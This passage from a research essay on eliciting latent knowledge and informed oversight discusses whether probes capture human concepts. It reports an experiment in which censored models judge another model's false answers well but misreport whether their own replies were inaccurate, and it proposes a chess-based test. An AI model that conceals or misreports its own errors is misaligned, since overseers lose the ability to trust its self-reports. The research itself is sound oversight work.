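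The model's report about its own behaviour was accurate, but no human reader would have understood it. The three cases from 2016 needed no translation between concepts, but here even an overseer who only wants to know how an agent behaves may need one. The researchers could recognise the synonym because they already knew the behaviour and could test the word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that even a feature that seems to match a human concept is a machine concept that partly overlaps with it. A probe for such a feature could pass every test where the two concepts overlap and fail where they differ.

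### Whether any result separates the two problems

If ELK and informed oversight are distinct, a method might solve one but fail at the other on the same model. Casademunt and colleagues come closest to testing this. They showed the censored models their own false answers. When the prompt attributed an answer to another model, the censored models judged its accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. When the prompt asked the model whether its own last reply had been inaccurate, the results were worse, and the smaller model reported an inaccuracy more often after true answers than after false ones.

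The model therefore revealed the same fact when the question was about the world but not when it was about the model's own conduct. Both questions required the same knowledge, and the model had the concepts for both. The result shows that the wording of a question affects whether a model reveals something, but not that one kind of knowledge is harder to translate than the other.

To test for that difference, researchers would have to keep the method fixed and vary how foreign the concept is to the overseer. None of these experiments does so, and each result is consistent with the two problems being either distinct or the same. Chess might allow such a test. Researchers could train a reporter for AlphaZero on beginners' answers about simple positions, then ask it who is winning in positions that beginners misjudge. A human simulator would give the beginner's answer and a direct translator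 would give AlphaZero's, and a grandmaster could tell which one the training had produced.
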